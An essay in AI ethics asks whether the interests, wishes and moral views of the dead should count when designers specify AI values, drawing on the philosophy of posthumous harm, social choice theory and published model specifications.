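# Should the interests of the dead count when we specify AI values?

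## What it would mean for the dead to count

When companies decide how their AI systems should behave, they also decide whose interests and opinions the systems take into account. The usual candidates are users, the wider public, future generations and sometimes animals. The dead seldom come up, although they left instructions, property, opinions and some of the text that AI systems learn from. Whether they should count in these decisions is a small question in AI ethics that draws on much older disputes in philosophy and law about what the living owe the dead.

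Suppose a man has found his late grandmother's diary, with a note in her handwriting asking the family never to publish it. He uploads photographs of the pages to one of today's AI assistants and asks it to transcribe them, edit them into a book and put the book on sale. He owns the diary and its copyright, and everyone who appears in it has died, so no living person's privacy is at stake.

The grandmother could matter here in three ways. The assistant might owe her consideration, which would make her note a reason to decline, or at least to raise the matter with her grandson. Her moral views, along with those of many other dead people, might have helped set the values that guide how the assistant handles private papers in general. She might also be the subject of a digital replica, a computer-generated imitation of a real person's voice, appearance or manner of speaking. The grandson could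 have the assistant imitate her from the diary's prose, then ask the imitation for permission.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't commit us to answering yes to the others. Parents owe a baby consideration but don't need its views on ethics. A designer might draw on Aristotle's ethics because the arguments are good, while doubting that anything done now could matter to Aristotle. A company can build a replica of someone while ignoring that person's interests and opinions. If the grandmother had left a second note forbidding imitations of her, consideration for her would count against making the replica at all.

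Developers already draw a line of this kind among the living. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, uses "principals" for those whose instructions a model should give weight to, such as users. It distinguishes them from people whose interests the model should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. The grandson is a principal. His grandmother could at most be something like a third party, and the instruction in her note is addressed to her family rather than the model.

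### Interests, wishes and moral views

A person has an interest in something if it can make her life go better or worse for her. A wish is something she wants to happen. A moral view is a belief about how people ought to act, and it usually concerns much more than her own affairs. The note records a wish. It may also have protected an interest, perhaps in her reputation, but people wish for many things that do them no good. Her moral view may have conflicted with her wish. She could have believed that families ought to publish wartime diaries for the historical record, and still have wanted hers left unpublished.

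How far a person's wishes and interests differ depends on what makes a life go well. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2025) describes Desire Satisfactionism, a theory on which it is bad in itself for a person when something she wants fails to happen. On that theory, wanting something gives her an interest in it. Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain. A hedonist who assumes that there is no afterlife will say that the grandmother has no stake in the book, because she will never feel anything about it. Whether events after death can be bad for the person who died is thus partly a dispute about well-being.

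The difference between a wish and an interest also affects what a system may do with a wish that looks mistaken. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Instead, the model should give the user relevant information, point out overlooked consequences, and leave the decision to them, without treating a forecast of their eventual choice as a choice already made. This works for the grandson but not for his grandmother, because nobody can put new facts to her. Her wish is a past preference, meaning one that its holder no longer has, whether through a change of mind or through death. Anyone who suspects that she would have relented by now can rely only on a forecast of what she would have chosen.

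We also need to distinguish harming someone, which means making things go worse for them, from wronging them, which means violating a duty we owe them. A baker who opens a better shop across the street harms the old baker without wronging him. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking and returns it undamaged with a full tank wrongs its owner but probably harms nobody. Heathwood suggests that if we can harm the dead, acts such as revealing their secrets or releasing a dead artist's work against the artist's wishes may be wrongful harms. But he also explains how ignoring a dead person's wishes could be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it may violate a right, break a promise, or use someone's property without consent. He notes that the philosopher Ernest Partridge accepts that people can wrong the dead but denies that people can harm them.

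That position may be unstable because, as Heathwood points out, someone who thinks a person must exist at a time to be harmed at that time may well think the same about having a right violated. The historian Antoon De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, holds that the dead, unlike human beings, cannot have interests, needs, rights or duties, now or later. If he is right, a duty to leave the diary alone must rest on something other than an interest or right the grandmother still has.

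This affects how someone drafting a model's values would word them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists harm minimization among the five values around which the company reorganized its guidance in October 2026. Taken alone, a rule against harm protects the grandmother only if publication can harm her, while a rule about keeping promises or respecting refusals might protect her even if publication can't harm her.

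### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Some designers hope to have the AI take its values from society instead of drafting such rules themselves. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines two versions of this approach. One is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. The other is "bottom-up" ethics, in which a system learns values from the people it deals with, much as children do. Baum treats both as social choice, which means deriving a group decision from the views of individuals. He objects that society has many aggregate views, and that which one a machine finds depends on three decisions. The first is standing, or whose interests or views count (Baum writes mostly of views). The second is measurement, or how to find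 out what those with standing want or believe. The third is aggregation, or how to combine the answers into one result.

Designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", in Baum's phrase, because the three decisions determine how the AI would reach an answer. A social choice process can reconsider its own membership, but only with the membership and voting rule it started with. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with men voting to enfranchise women. Similarly, if a process starts with only the living, the dead will be included only if the living admit them. The dead are in a worse position than women were, because they cannot campaign.

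Baum discusses many candidates for standing but does not mention the dead. He considers whether to exclude violent and antisocial people, and notes that any such exclusion relies on ideas of madness and unfitness that have changed a great deal over time. He thinks excluding children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15) may matter little so long as their parents have standing. He worries more about future generations, because present people tend to discount them and there may be enormously many of them. He also considers animals, plants and ecosystems, extraterrestrials, technologically enhanced "posthumans" and AI systems themselves.

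Nothing in Baum's argument rules out the dead, and two of the reasons he discusses for using social choice have different implications for them. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. That helps the grandmother only if decisions made now can affect her, which is the disputed point. The other reason is that a group may judge better than one person. This doesn't depend on whether anything can still happen to the people consulted, so it could favour including the moral views of the dead even if they have no interests left, or excluding those views if they were worse. An opponent might cite a principle that Baum quotes from the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 took it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Marglin was writing about the discount rate, and Baum cites him on the neglect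 of future people, but the axiom also excludes the dead. Anyone who rejects it in order to include future people needs a further reason to exclude the dead.

Even living people's values are hard to measure. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses against present ones. The annual discount rates ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity, and he attributes much of the spread to how people were asked. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and either could be taken as reflecting her true view. The diary raises the same difficulty, because the grandmother wrote that nobody should publish it but kept it for decades when she could have burned it.

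For beings that nobody can survey or observe, Baum falls back on measurement by proxy, in which someone else states the views they would have. He has future generations and ecosystems in mind. The dead are easier to represent than either in one respect, because they once had views and often wrote some of them down.

Baum uses the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 to show that aggregating individual rankings need not produce a group ranking. Suppose the family must choose between publishing the diary, sealing it for fifty years and burning it. The grandson would rather burn it than seal it, and his aunt cannot bear to destroy it.

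| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandson | Publish | Burn | Seal |
| Aunt | Seal | Publish | Burn |
| Grandmother | Burn | Seal | Publish |

Two of the three prefer publishing to burning, two prefer burning to sealing, and two prefer sealing to publishing, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. If the grandmother's preferences don't count, burning drops out because both living relatives prefer publishing to it, and they split evenly between publishing and sealing.

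Her row in the table is partly a guess, though. The note rules out publication but doesn't indicate whether she preferred burning or sealing. If the aunt acts as her proxy and reports that she would have wanted the diary sealed first and burned second, then sealing, the aunt's own first choice, beats each alternative by two to one. The aunt may be honest, and even right. Baum argues in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, that people need ethics to tell good manipulations of an aggregate from bad ones. The dead pose an added problem because they can never correct a mistaken report of their views.

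### How a model gets its values

Developers currently combine several methods to give a model values. They train it on a large body of human text, write a specification of the behaviour they want, and train it further on feedback, either from people who judge its answers or from an AI model that checks them against written principles. Anthropic uses its constitution to supply these principles. Fortune (2026) reports that the model critiques and revises its own responses during training, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback.

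Dead authors wrote part of the training text, so they already influence what models produce, but this influence doesn't give the dead standing. Nobody chose those authors to represent the dead, and the grandmother, whose diary sat in a drawer, contributed nothing. Human feedback excludes the dead because raters have to read the answers. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe learning from such feedback as a form of social choice that its practitioners often fail to recognize. They agree with Seth Baum that standing, measurement and aggregation remain moral choices, and that leaving them to a crowd moves the moral problem somewhere less visible.

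The remaining option is the written specification, where a developer could include a sentence about the dead. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a drafting process in which anyone at the company can comment and dozens of people have contributed text. It also gives a reason not to wait for more intelligent models to settle such matters, which is that intelligence alone does not tell anyone which trade-offs to make between values. A more capable assistant might read the grandmother's handwriting better and guess her motives more accurately, but it would still need to know whether her note should weigh against her grandson's request.

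### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Philosophical argument bears most directly on whether anyone owes the dead consideration, and on whether their wishes should carry weight in a collective decision. It can show what a position commits its holder to. But philosophers have not agreed on the underlying theory of well-being, as Heathwood concedes, so designers are unlikely to have a proof soon. Written proposals for AI values are more limited evidence. They show whom designers have chosen to include and sometimes why, but an omission like Seth Baum's may be an oversight rather than a judgement.

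Surveys and experiments can show what people believe about the dead and what they want for themselves after death. A majority may be wrong about the ethics, but a company that wants the public to accept its choices has reason to know what the majority thinks. Statutes and court rulings are useful because people have had to apply them, and they answer practical questions such as who may speak for a dead person and for how long. They are poor evidence that the dead have interests, because a legislature may protect a dead person's property and rights purely for the benefit of the heirs.

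Researchers can study digital replicas already in use to learn who commissioned them, what they were made to say and who objected. A family's delight in a replica is not evidence that it is accurate. Accuracy has to be tested, and tests work best on living people, because researchers can compare a system's guess about someone's views with the person's own answer. For the dead, they can usually check the guess only against whatever the person left behind. Researchers can also assume that the dead have standing, choose a weight for their interests, and calculate what changes. The calculation cannot justify the weight, but it can show that a choice that seems momentous makes no practical difference, or that a seemingly harmless rule of one person, one vote would let the dead outvote everyone alive.

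## Philosophical argument: can events after death be bad for the person who died?

Suppose Zed asks his family to cremate him, but after his death they bury him instead. He no longer exists, so he never finds out. Heathwood, who gives this example in a handbook chapter on posthumous harm, suspects that most people would deny that the burial is bad for Zed. Many philosophers disagree. If those philosophers are right, an AI system that considers everyone's interests has to consider some interests of the dead.

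The puzzle depends on there being no afterlife. If Zed could see his burial and mind it, it would upset him in the ordinary way. Heathwood also assumes that Zed doesn't go on existing as a corpse. *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* reports that writers on the subject generally agree that nobody can harm or wrong the remains themselves. The puzzle is also separate from the older question of whether death is bad for the person who dies. Somebody could think that dying young was terrible for Zed, because it deprived him of decades of good life, and also that nothing his family did afterwards was bad for him.

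Some philosophers define harm as leaving a person worse off than he was before, by which definition a man who no longer exists may be impossible to harm. Fred Feldman suspected that the concept might work in some such way, but he pointed out that the burial could still be bad for Zed in another sense, by making his life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. Heathwood regards that possibility as no less important, so whether events after death can be bad for the person who died need not depend on how we define "harm".

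### What theories of well-being imply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), by Steven Luper, gives a formula for how good or bad an event is for someone. In slightly simplified notation it is:

V(S, E) = IV(S, W) − IV(S, W*)

The value of an event E for a person S is V(S, E) = IV(S, W) − IV(S, W*). W is the actual world, and W* is the most similar world in which E doesn't happen. IV is the value of S's whole life in a given world, which we get by adding up whatever is good in itself for S and subtracting whatever is bad in itself. If V(S, E) is negative, E is bad for S.

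Theories of well-being differ over what counts toward the value of a life. Suppose Zed wanted to be cremated but was buried, and his life is worth 60 before we consider his funeral. The burial brings him neither pleasure nor pain, so for a hedonist his life is worth 60 either way, and V, the value of the burial for him, is zero. A desire theorist might add 5 for a cremation and subtract 5 for a burial. Zed's life is then worth 55 instead of 65, so V is −10.

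On objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Many lists include knowledge as a good, and a list might also include false belief as an evil. Heathwood imagines the actor Christopher Walken dying this year believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, Walken's life contained one more false belief than if Tarantino had won. The same is true of Zed's life if he died trusting his family to cremate him and they didn't.

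Knowing someone's theory of well-being doesn't always tell us what they think about Zed. Feldman has defended a form of hedonism on which pleasure in something true is worth more, so any pleasure Zed took in the thought of his cremation would be worth less once his family buried him. Some desire theorists exclude desires about what happens after death. Heathwood concludes that we probably can't find the right theory first and then apply it to the dead, because our judgements about cases like Zed's are part of the evidence for the theory.

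### The argument from unfelt harm

Aristotle reported a common belief that good and bad things can happen to a dead man just as they can to a living man who is unaware of them. Modern defenders of posthumous harm have built an argument on that comparison:

1. Something can be bad for a person without making any difference to what the person experiences.
2. If so, something that happens after a person's death can be bad for that person.
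3. Therefore, events after death can be bad for the person who died.

Thomas Nagel supported the first step with the example of a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face. The man never suspects this and never notices any loss from it. Nagel thought the betrayal was still a misfortune for him. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because the betrayal was already bad for us.

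Robert Nozick's experience machine supports the same step. Someone connected to the machine thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend, but she is floating in a tank. Many people judge a real life better than hers, even if the two feel exactly the same from the inside. In *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, Dees (2019) imagines that Robin connects Reginald to the machine without his knowledge. Reginald lives and dies there believing that he has a loving marriage, two accomplished children and a Nobel Prize. Dees thinks that Robin has harmed him profoundly.

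These cases are apparent counterexamples to the Experience Requirement, the principle that nothing is good or bad for a person unless it makes a difference to her experience. An event can make such a difference without her knowing about it. If she is turned down for a job because of a secret slander, the slander has changed her experience even if she never learns of it. A counterexample therefore needs a victim whose experience the event doesn't change, even indirectly. The principle still has some appeal, and Shelly Kagan has asked how anything could benefit a person if it never affects her.

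The sceptic James Stacey Taylor tries to explain Nagel's case of the betrayed man without implying that the dead can be harmed. He argues that the man is harmed because he would have wanted to live differently if he had known. Dees replies that this counts far too many things as harms. By this reasoning, a school friend who would have gone out with him if he had asked harmed him by not saying so, since he would have acted quite differently had he known. Taylor's account may also allow events after death to harm people, since an author might write her books differently today if she knew that readers a century from now would prefer them that way.

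The second step relies on the idea that it would be odd if a person's misfortunes had to stop at death. Jeff McMahan imagines a man whose life's work collapses without his knowledge, either shortly before he is killed or shortly afterwards, and finds it hard to believe that the timing matters. Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, makes the point with King Priam of Troy. If Priam had died while the Greek fleet was still at sea and nobody in Troy had heard of it, he would have died content, shortly before the Greeks destroyed his city and killed his children. Scarre doubts that this would have made everything all right for him, and adds that in one way this death would be worse, because Priam would have died deluded.

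### The missing subject

The second step does not account for a difference between Zed and Nagel's betrayed man, who still exists while his friends laugh at him. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. The same reasoning applies to everything that happens after death. If harm needs a victim and Zed no longer exists, the burial cannot harm him.

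Philosophers call the principle behind this the Existence Requirement: something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists at that time. The words "in itself" are needed because an event can harm someone who doesn't exist yet. If a company dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later, the dumping may well harm him by making him ill. But it is the illness that is bad in itself, and Jules exists when he has it. Zed doesn't exist at any time after the burial, so it can't make him ill later.

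Luper's entry reconstructs the Epicurean argument in terms of causes. An event can affect Zed only by causing some change in him. The burial can't do that after his death, because he no longer exists, or during his life, because it hasn't happened yet. If an event can harm someone only by affecting him, the burial doesn't harm Zed at either time.

### When does the burial harm Zed?

George Pitcher, Joel Feinberg in his later work, and Luper all answer that the burial harms Zed while he is alive. Pitcher distinguished describing a dead person such as Zed as he is now, "mouldering, perhaps, in a grave", from describing him as he was during his life. *How to conceive the dignity of the dead* presents this distinction as a common response to the problem of the missing subject. The victim on this view is the living Zed, called the antemortem person.

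The usual explanation is the desire-frustration account, on which an event after Zed's death harms him if, and because, it frustrates a desire he had. Suppose he decided at forty that he wanted to be cremated, died at fifty, and was not cremated. He was worse off for those ten years because he wanted something he wasn't going to get. Feinberg dates the start of such a harm to when the person acquires the interest.

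Critics object that a funeral can't change the decade before it. Defenders answer with cases like Heathwood's last cigarette. Mia lights a cigarette today and announces that it is the last she will ever smoke, but in five years she has another. The later cigarette makes her announcement false without causing any change in the past. Her announcement was about the future, so its truth depends on what happens later. In the same way, Zed's desire at forty was about what would happen after his death, so whether it would go unfulfilled depends on what his family does. Some defenders add that the harm was there all along and that we learn of it only at the funeral.

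Taylor accepts that the later cigarette involves no backward causation, but says that defenders of posthumous harm still have to show the same about harming. Heathwood thinks they can. If a frustrated desire is bad for a person at the time he has it, we need only add that Zed's desire was frustrated, and the burial makes that true, again without backward causation. Joan Callahan objects that a negligent undertaker would then be to blame years before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti pointed out that this doesn't follow, because we can date the harm to Zed's lifetime and the blame to the undertaker's act.

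The charge of backward causation therefore fails, but it is harder to show that the change in Zed harmed him. Dees compares it to a change that Shakespeare has undergone simply because time has passed: he has now been dead for more than four hundred years. Such changes are easy to understand, and hardly any of them are harms. The cigarette case shows that Zed's past desire can acquire a new description without any strange causes, but it gives us no reason to think that his life was worse for it. That reason would have to come from the desire theory itself, or from our reactions to cases like Priam's.

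Placing the harm in Zed's lifetime raises other problems. It seems to imply that people are harmed when nobody acts on desires they gave up long ago, such as a six-year-old's wish to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Asker (2024) argues in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* that the principle behind the desire-based defence gives implausible results in some such cases. It may also follow that nobody has a reason to prevent the harm. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who doesn't know whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. The patient should hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. If we may ignore past suffering in this way, perhaps the family may ignore a harm that belongs to Zed's forties. Heathwood mentions several grounds for doubting this: other people may have less reason than the patient to disregard his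 past, desires may differ from pain in this respect, and past harms might matter less without ceasing to matter.

Other philosophers say the burial harms Zed when it takes place, after his death. They then have to identify a victim or argue that the harm doesn't need one. In the 1970s Feinberg proposed that a person's interests survive death and are themselves the victims. He later gave this up because it treated each interest as a little person. Daniel Sperling proposed a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé proposed that people continue after death as abstract objects. It is hard to see how Zed could turn into either of these, or how anything could be good or bad for an entity that isn't conscious.

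Dees's candidate is the person's life, which he argues is an object that people make and leave behind, as Michelangelo left the *Pietà*. When Laszlo Toth attacked the statue with a hammer in 1972, he damaged it even though Michelangelo had been dead for four centuries. Dees thinks that slander or a broken promise can damage a life in the same way, at the moment it occurs, so he doesn't have to place the harm in the past. But damage to a statue isn't damage to the sculptor. Belliotti also thinks that events after death can diminish a person's life, but he denies that this harms the person.

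Harriet Baber rejects the Existence Requirement and accepts that there can be harm without an existing victim. The view that a frustrated desire is bad for us at the time the desire is about also faces a problem in cases involving living people. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne becomes a baseball fan and wishes, years afterwards, that the Dodgers had won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. It would be strange to say that the defeat was bad for her in 2018, when she had no interest in baseball.

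The remaining option is that the burial harms Zed at no particular time. Nagel suggested that a person can have an exact place in time even though the good and bad things that befall him do not. Luper uses the formula for the value of an event to make the related point that something can make a life worse as a whole without making any stretch of it worse, so a defender of posthumous harm doesn't have to say when the harm occurs. Heathwood objects that headaches are bad for us while we have them, and that a rule that only posthumous misfortunes lack dates looks ad hoc. The two positions may be closer than they seem, since Luper is talking about a life's total value and Heathwood about the items that make it up. But the burial can lower Zed's total only by changing one of those items. For a desire theorist, that item is a desire he had between forty and fifty, and it is natural to say that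 it was bad for him then.

### The sceptics' case

Christopher Belshaw thinks that all of this rests on a mistake about what harm is. On his view, saying that an event harmed a person means that the person's inner state has got worse, or is worse than it would be if the event had not happened. Zed's condition in his forties was the same whichever funeral he was going to get. Belshaw also imagines that you spend years on a book that flops after your death. Your experience would have been no different if the book had done well. He also separates having an interest in something from its being in one's interests. A researcher who devotes her career to curing lung cancer has an interest in a cure, but Belshaw sees no way in which it is good for her if someone else finds one after her death.

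Scarre replies that Belshaw assumes a subjective view of well-being, on which only the quality of experience counts, and that this view is part of what is in dispute. But he also offers a case that favours the sceptics. A painter called Vin Gough craves recognition, sells almost nothing and dies miserable in a garret. Years later critics hail him as a master. He has achieved what he wanted, but it sounds strained to say that his wretched life was going better than he knew. Scarre explains this by saying that well-being has both felt and unfelt parts, and that we focus on Gough's misery in his story but on the ruin of Priam's projects in Priam's. A more confident Gough who painted for posterity would be a better candidate for posthumous benefit. This is plausible, but it means our reactions to such stories depend heavily on how someone tells them.

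Even a desire theorist can side with the sceptics by restricting which desires count. Some restriction seems necessary. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness, strongly hoping that he would recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. Mark Overvold proposed a restriction which, as Heathwood presents it, counts a desire towards your well-being only if it is for something that can happen at a time only if you exist at that time. Zed's burial can happen when he no longer exists, so his wish about it doesn't count. Luper's entry describes Overvold's restriction differently, as admitting only desires that make essential reference to oneself. Zed's wish would pass this test because it concerns *his* remains. Whether Zed's wish counts therefore depends on which version we adopt, though both exclude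 Parfit's hope for the stranger.

We therefore don't need the stricter version to deal with remote desires, and it also rules out many other desires. For example, it excludes a living mother's wish that her daughter get well, because the daughter could recover without her. Scarre thinks that even the milder version excludes too much. Aristotle may have wanted his son Nicomachus to be happy for Nicomachus's own sake, without thinking of him as "my son", and Scarre finds it perverse that a less selfish love should make the son's fate irrelevant to the father's well-being. Overvold adopted the stricter version because he could not see how anything that happens after a person has ceased to exist could contribute to that person's self-interest, which is a reason only for people who already share that conviction.

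Ernest Partridge responds most directly, by reversing the argument from unfelt harm. He argues that because events after death can't harm anyone, unfelt harm must be impossible too. Partridge and Callahan both hold that an interest can't exist without the person who has it, so a person's interests end at death. This position is consistent, but it requires accepting that the friends who despised Nagel's man did him no harm.

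Cécile Fabre holds that an event harms someone only if it affects his experience for the worse, but she counts making an experience false as one way of affecting it. If Jill secretly betrays Jack during his life, she harms him because his experience of their friendship no longer matches the truth. If she betrays him after his death, he has no experiences left for her to falsify. A sceptic about posthumous harm can therefore say that undiscovered betrayal harms the living but not the dead. Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, thinks that this account misidentifies the harm. If a scholar's work collapses without her knowledge, the main problem is that she has failed to accomplish anything, not that she holds a false belief about her work. She would have failed just as much if the collapse had come a week after her funeral.

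Bowen's objection seems right about achievements, and it may also apply to the grandmother who asked her family never to publish her diary, if she had worked to protect her privacy. It is weaker for Zed, who wasn't trying to accomplish much. People who find Priam's case convincing but not Zed's may be responding to this difference rather than to anything about death.

### Wrongs and rights without harm

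Someone who doubts that the dead can be harmed can still think that Zed's family did something wrong. Partridge, Callahan and Taylor explain the wrong by its effect on the living. People want some control over what happens after they die, so they maintain practices, such as making wills, that give them confidence that others will carry out their wishes. Disregarding Zed's wishes weakens a practice that everyone else relies on.

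Dees tests this explanation on two medical cases. In the first, Antonio always refused to be an organ donor, but his wife Claire authorizes donation after his death. Hospitals and donor organizations exist partly because people trust them, so the damage to a practice is easy to identify. In the second, Tyrone, who is 27 and has never been keen on having children, dies in a car crash, and his mother orders the doctors to retrieve his sperm so that she can have a grandchild. Almost nobody has thought about such a situation or has expectations about it, so there is little practice to damage. If overriding Tyrone still seems wrong, there must be another reason. Dees adds that if the dead have no interests, it would be more honest to teach people to stop worrying about their posthumous wishes than to maintain institutions that encourage those wishes.

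Taylor also argues that saying someone wronged the dead may only mean that he committed a wrong *involving* them. A liar who slanders a dead man breaks a moral rule against lying without necessarily wronging anyone. Scarre doubts that this captures what we think about someone who promises a dying friend to look after his children and then abandons them. He prefers to treat wrongs as Pitcher treated harms, so that the person wronged is the friend as he was before he died.

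Bowen approaches the question through rights. In his sense, Zed has a right against his family to be cremated only if they *owe* it to him. On the Will Theory, a right gives its holder some control over another person's duty, such as the power to waive it, and the dead cannot exercise control. On the Interest Theory, rights depend on interests. Bowen distinguishes a version that requires only that the family's duty serve Zed's interests from one, which he prefers for moral rights, that requires Zed's interests to help justify the duty.

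Matthew Kramer has argued that the dead can hold legal rights because they remain present in the lives of others through memories, influence and possessions. Bowen objects that Shakespeare would then keep his rights for centuries longer than an ordinary person who died on the same day. A notorious tyrant would also keep his rights longer than an ordinary person, and someone who died without friends or family would apparently have none. Interests that depend on memory and influence also seem to belong to the people who remember the dead. Bowen instead argues that the dead themselves have interests, for much the same reasons the living do, since many of our desires and achievements depend on things we never experience.

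This makes the rights of the dead possible, but it won't help Partridge, because it relies on the premises that lead to posthumous harm. Rights without harm require a broader notion of interests than well-being. Bowen describes one such view, on which a person's interests are the things she cares about and has reason to care about. It can explain why people have an interest in not being interfered with for their own good, even when the interference benefits them. On that view, Zed could have an interest in deciding what happens to his body even if neither funeral made his life better. Levenbook suggests another way in *Welfare and Harm After Death*. She argues that once an existing person has a right, it determines which actions by others would satisfy or violate it, and that this remains so after the person dies. She uses this point to defend posthumous harm, but someone who rejects posthumous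 harm could use it too.

### What each position would ask of an AI system

Suppose now that Zed dies without family or friends. A city uses an AI system to arrange funerals, and the system has the only copy of his request. Burial is slightly cheaper. The designers have told the system to choose whatever best serves everyone's interests overall.

If the designers accept the Experience Requirement, the system should give Zed's own interests no weight and consider only the living. That doesn't automatically favour burial, because the system arranges thousands of funerals, and people might lose confidence in the city if they learned that it discards requests whenever nobody is around to complain. This reason weakens as the chance of discovery falls, and disappears if the system can keep its policy secret. Designers who adopt Overvold's strict version of the desire theory should reach the same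 result, despite Zed's signed request.

On the desire-frustration account, the system has to count the interests Zed had when he wrote the request, even though he had no friends. It would need to estimate how much he cared about being cremated, and whether he wanted it for its own sake or only to save his relatives trouble. If he wanted it only for their sake and has no relatives, the reason for his request is gone. The system should also count benefits to the dead, such as when someone finishes a project they left incomplete. The dispute over when the loss occurs makes little difference here, because the system counts the same loss whether it belongs to Zed's forties, to the day of the burial or to no time at all. The exception is a system that ignores past harms, which would give Zed's loss no weight if it dated the loss to his lifetime.

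An objective-list theory could require an AI system to protect people from things they never minded. Levenbook counts degradation as bad for a person regardless of her attitude, and argues that someone can degrade a woman in a coma or a person who has died. This could matter more for digital replicas than for funerals. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* considers how a conversational replica might harm the deceased, the bot, the living and society. If someone asked for a replica that humiliated a dead comedian, a system following Levenbook would count the humiliation against the request even if the comedian would have laughed. A system following the desire-frustration account would first need to find out whether he would have minded.

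If the family in the original case wronged Zed without harming him, no adjustment to the weights will make the system behave correctly, because adding up interests is the wrong procedure. The designers would have to give it a separate rule, such as one against overriding a person's clear refusal or instruction about their own body just to save money. They would also have to decide whom the rule protects. If it exists to reassure the living about their own funerals, the city's residents could vote to abolish it, but if the city owes the cremation to Zed, only he could have released the city from that duty.

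## Philosophical argument: do the wishes of the dead carry weight in collective decisions?

The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. Brandt thought that someone planning for the boy's lifetime well-being could ignore this desire, and he observed that we ignore our own past desires too. He wasn't writing about the dead, but Heathwood points out that anyone with a wish about what happens after his death will no longer have that wish when the time comes. If the boy's wish stops mattering because it is in the past, the same seems true of Zed's wish to be cremated and of whatever the dead wanted for the societies they left behind.

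### Responses to the roller-coaster case

The simplest response is to count a wish only if its holder still has it when the time comes to act on it. Heathwood calls this Concurrentism. It explains why the man of fifty can stay on the ground, and it excludes every wish of the dead. It also excludes wishes that people form because they expect to change. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that he will grow selfish with age, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it, and years later he does ask. Concurrentism implies that the young man's wish no longer counts at all, which is hard to believe.

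Parfit suggested that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans an afternoon walk usually wants it only if she still feels like walking then, so if she doesn't, staying at home frustrates no desire. The boy's wish may have lapsed in this way. Zed's did not, because people who want to be cremated hardly ever make that conditional on still wanting it after they die. This distinction would let the wishes of the dead count while discounting the boy's, but only if the boy's wish was conditional. Suppose he had insisted at six that he wanted the ride even if he no longer felt like it at fifty. Heathwood still finds it implausible that missing the ride would be at all bad for the man.

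Heathwood also doubts that it matters why the wish has gone. The son changed his mind, whereas Zed died, but Heathwood argues that if the son had lost his desire through a bump on the head, we could still ignore it on his birthday.

The proposal also gives odd results when opinions change over time. Suppose two sisters agreed in 1950 that unmarried couples should not live together. One died the following year, and the other changed her mind in the 1970s. We would now discard the survivor's old view and keep the dead sister's, although the dead sister might also have changed her mind had she lived longer. Across a population, the proposal would preserve the support that an abandoned opinion had among people who died early. This matters less for a wish about cremation, which people don't usually give up as society changes.

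The last response is that frustrating a past desire does harm someone, but that we may ignore the harm once it is past, as Parfit's patient would ignore yesterday's surgery. But Parfit noticed that we don't treat other people's past suffering as we treat our own. He imagined living in exile and learning that his mother had suffered for months before she died, and thought it would be little comfort that her suffering was over. It is always other people who decide what to do about a dead person's wishes, so a bias that makes sense in the patient's own case may not justify ignoring the harm.

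### Adding up past preferences

Brandt's puzzle becomes a problem for collective decisions when a theory tells us to add up people's preferences. One such theory is preference utilitarianism, which says we should satisfy people's preferences as much as possible overall. R. M. Hare, who defended a version of it, classified preferences by when a person has them and the time they concern. Wanting a drink now is a now-for-now preference, and wanting a quiet funeral is a now-for-then preference. Hare's account of prudence gave weight to what people want at each time for that same time, which leaves out wishes about what happens after death.

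In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether utilitarians should treat a past preference about the present "on a par" with a present one, so that only the strength of each matters. He finds the answers "never", "always" and "sometimes" all unsatisfactory.

Some people think that preferences that no longer exist never count, because nobody can satisfy them. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that satisfying a desire only requires the desired event to occur, and that we understand perfectly well what it would be to carry out a deathbed wish. A better reason would be that only the pleasure of experiencing a satisfied preference has value. But then a father's wish for his daughters to be happy, whether or not he ever hears about it, would count only to the extent that its fulfilment brought him pleasure. Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that Hare overlooked this drawback.

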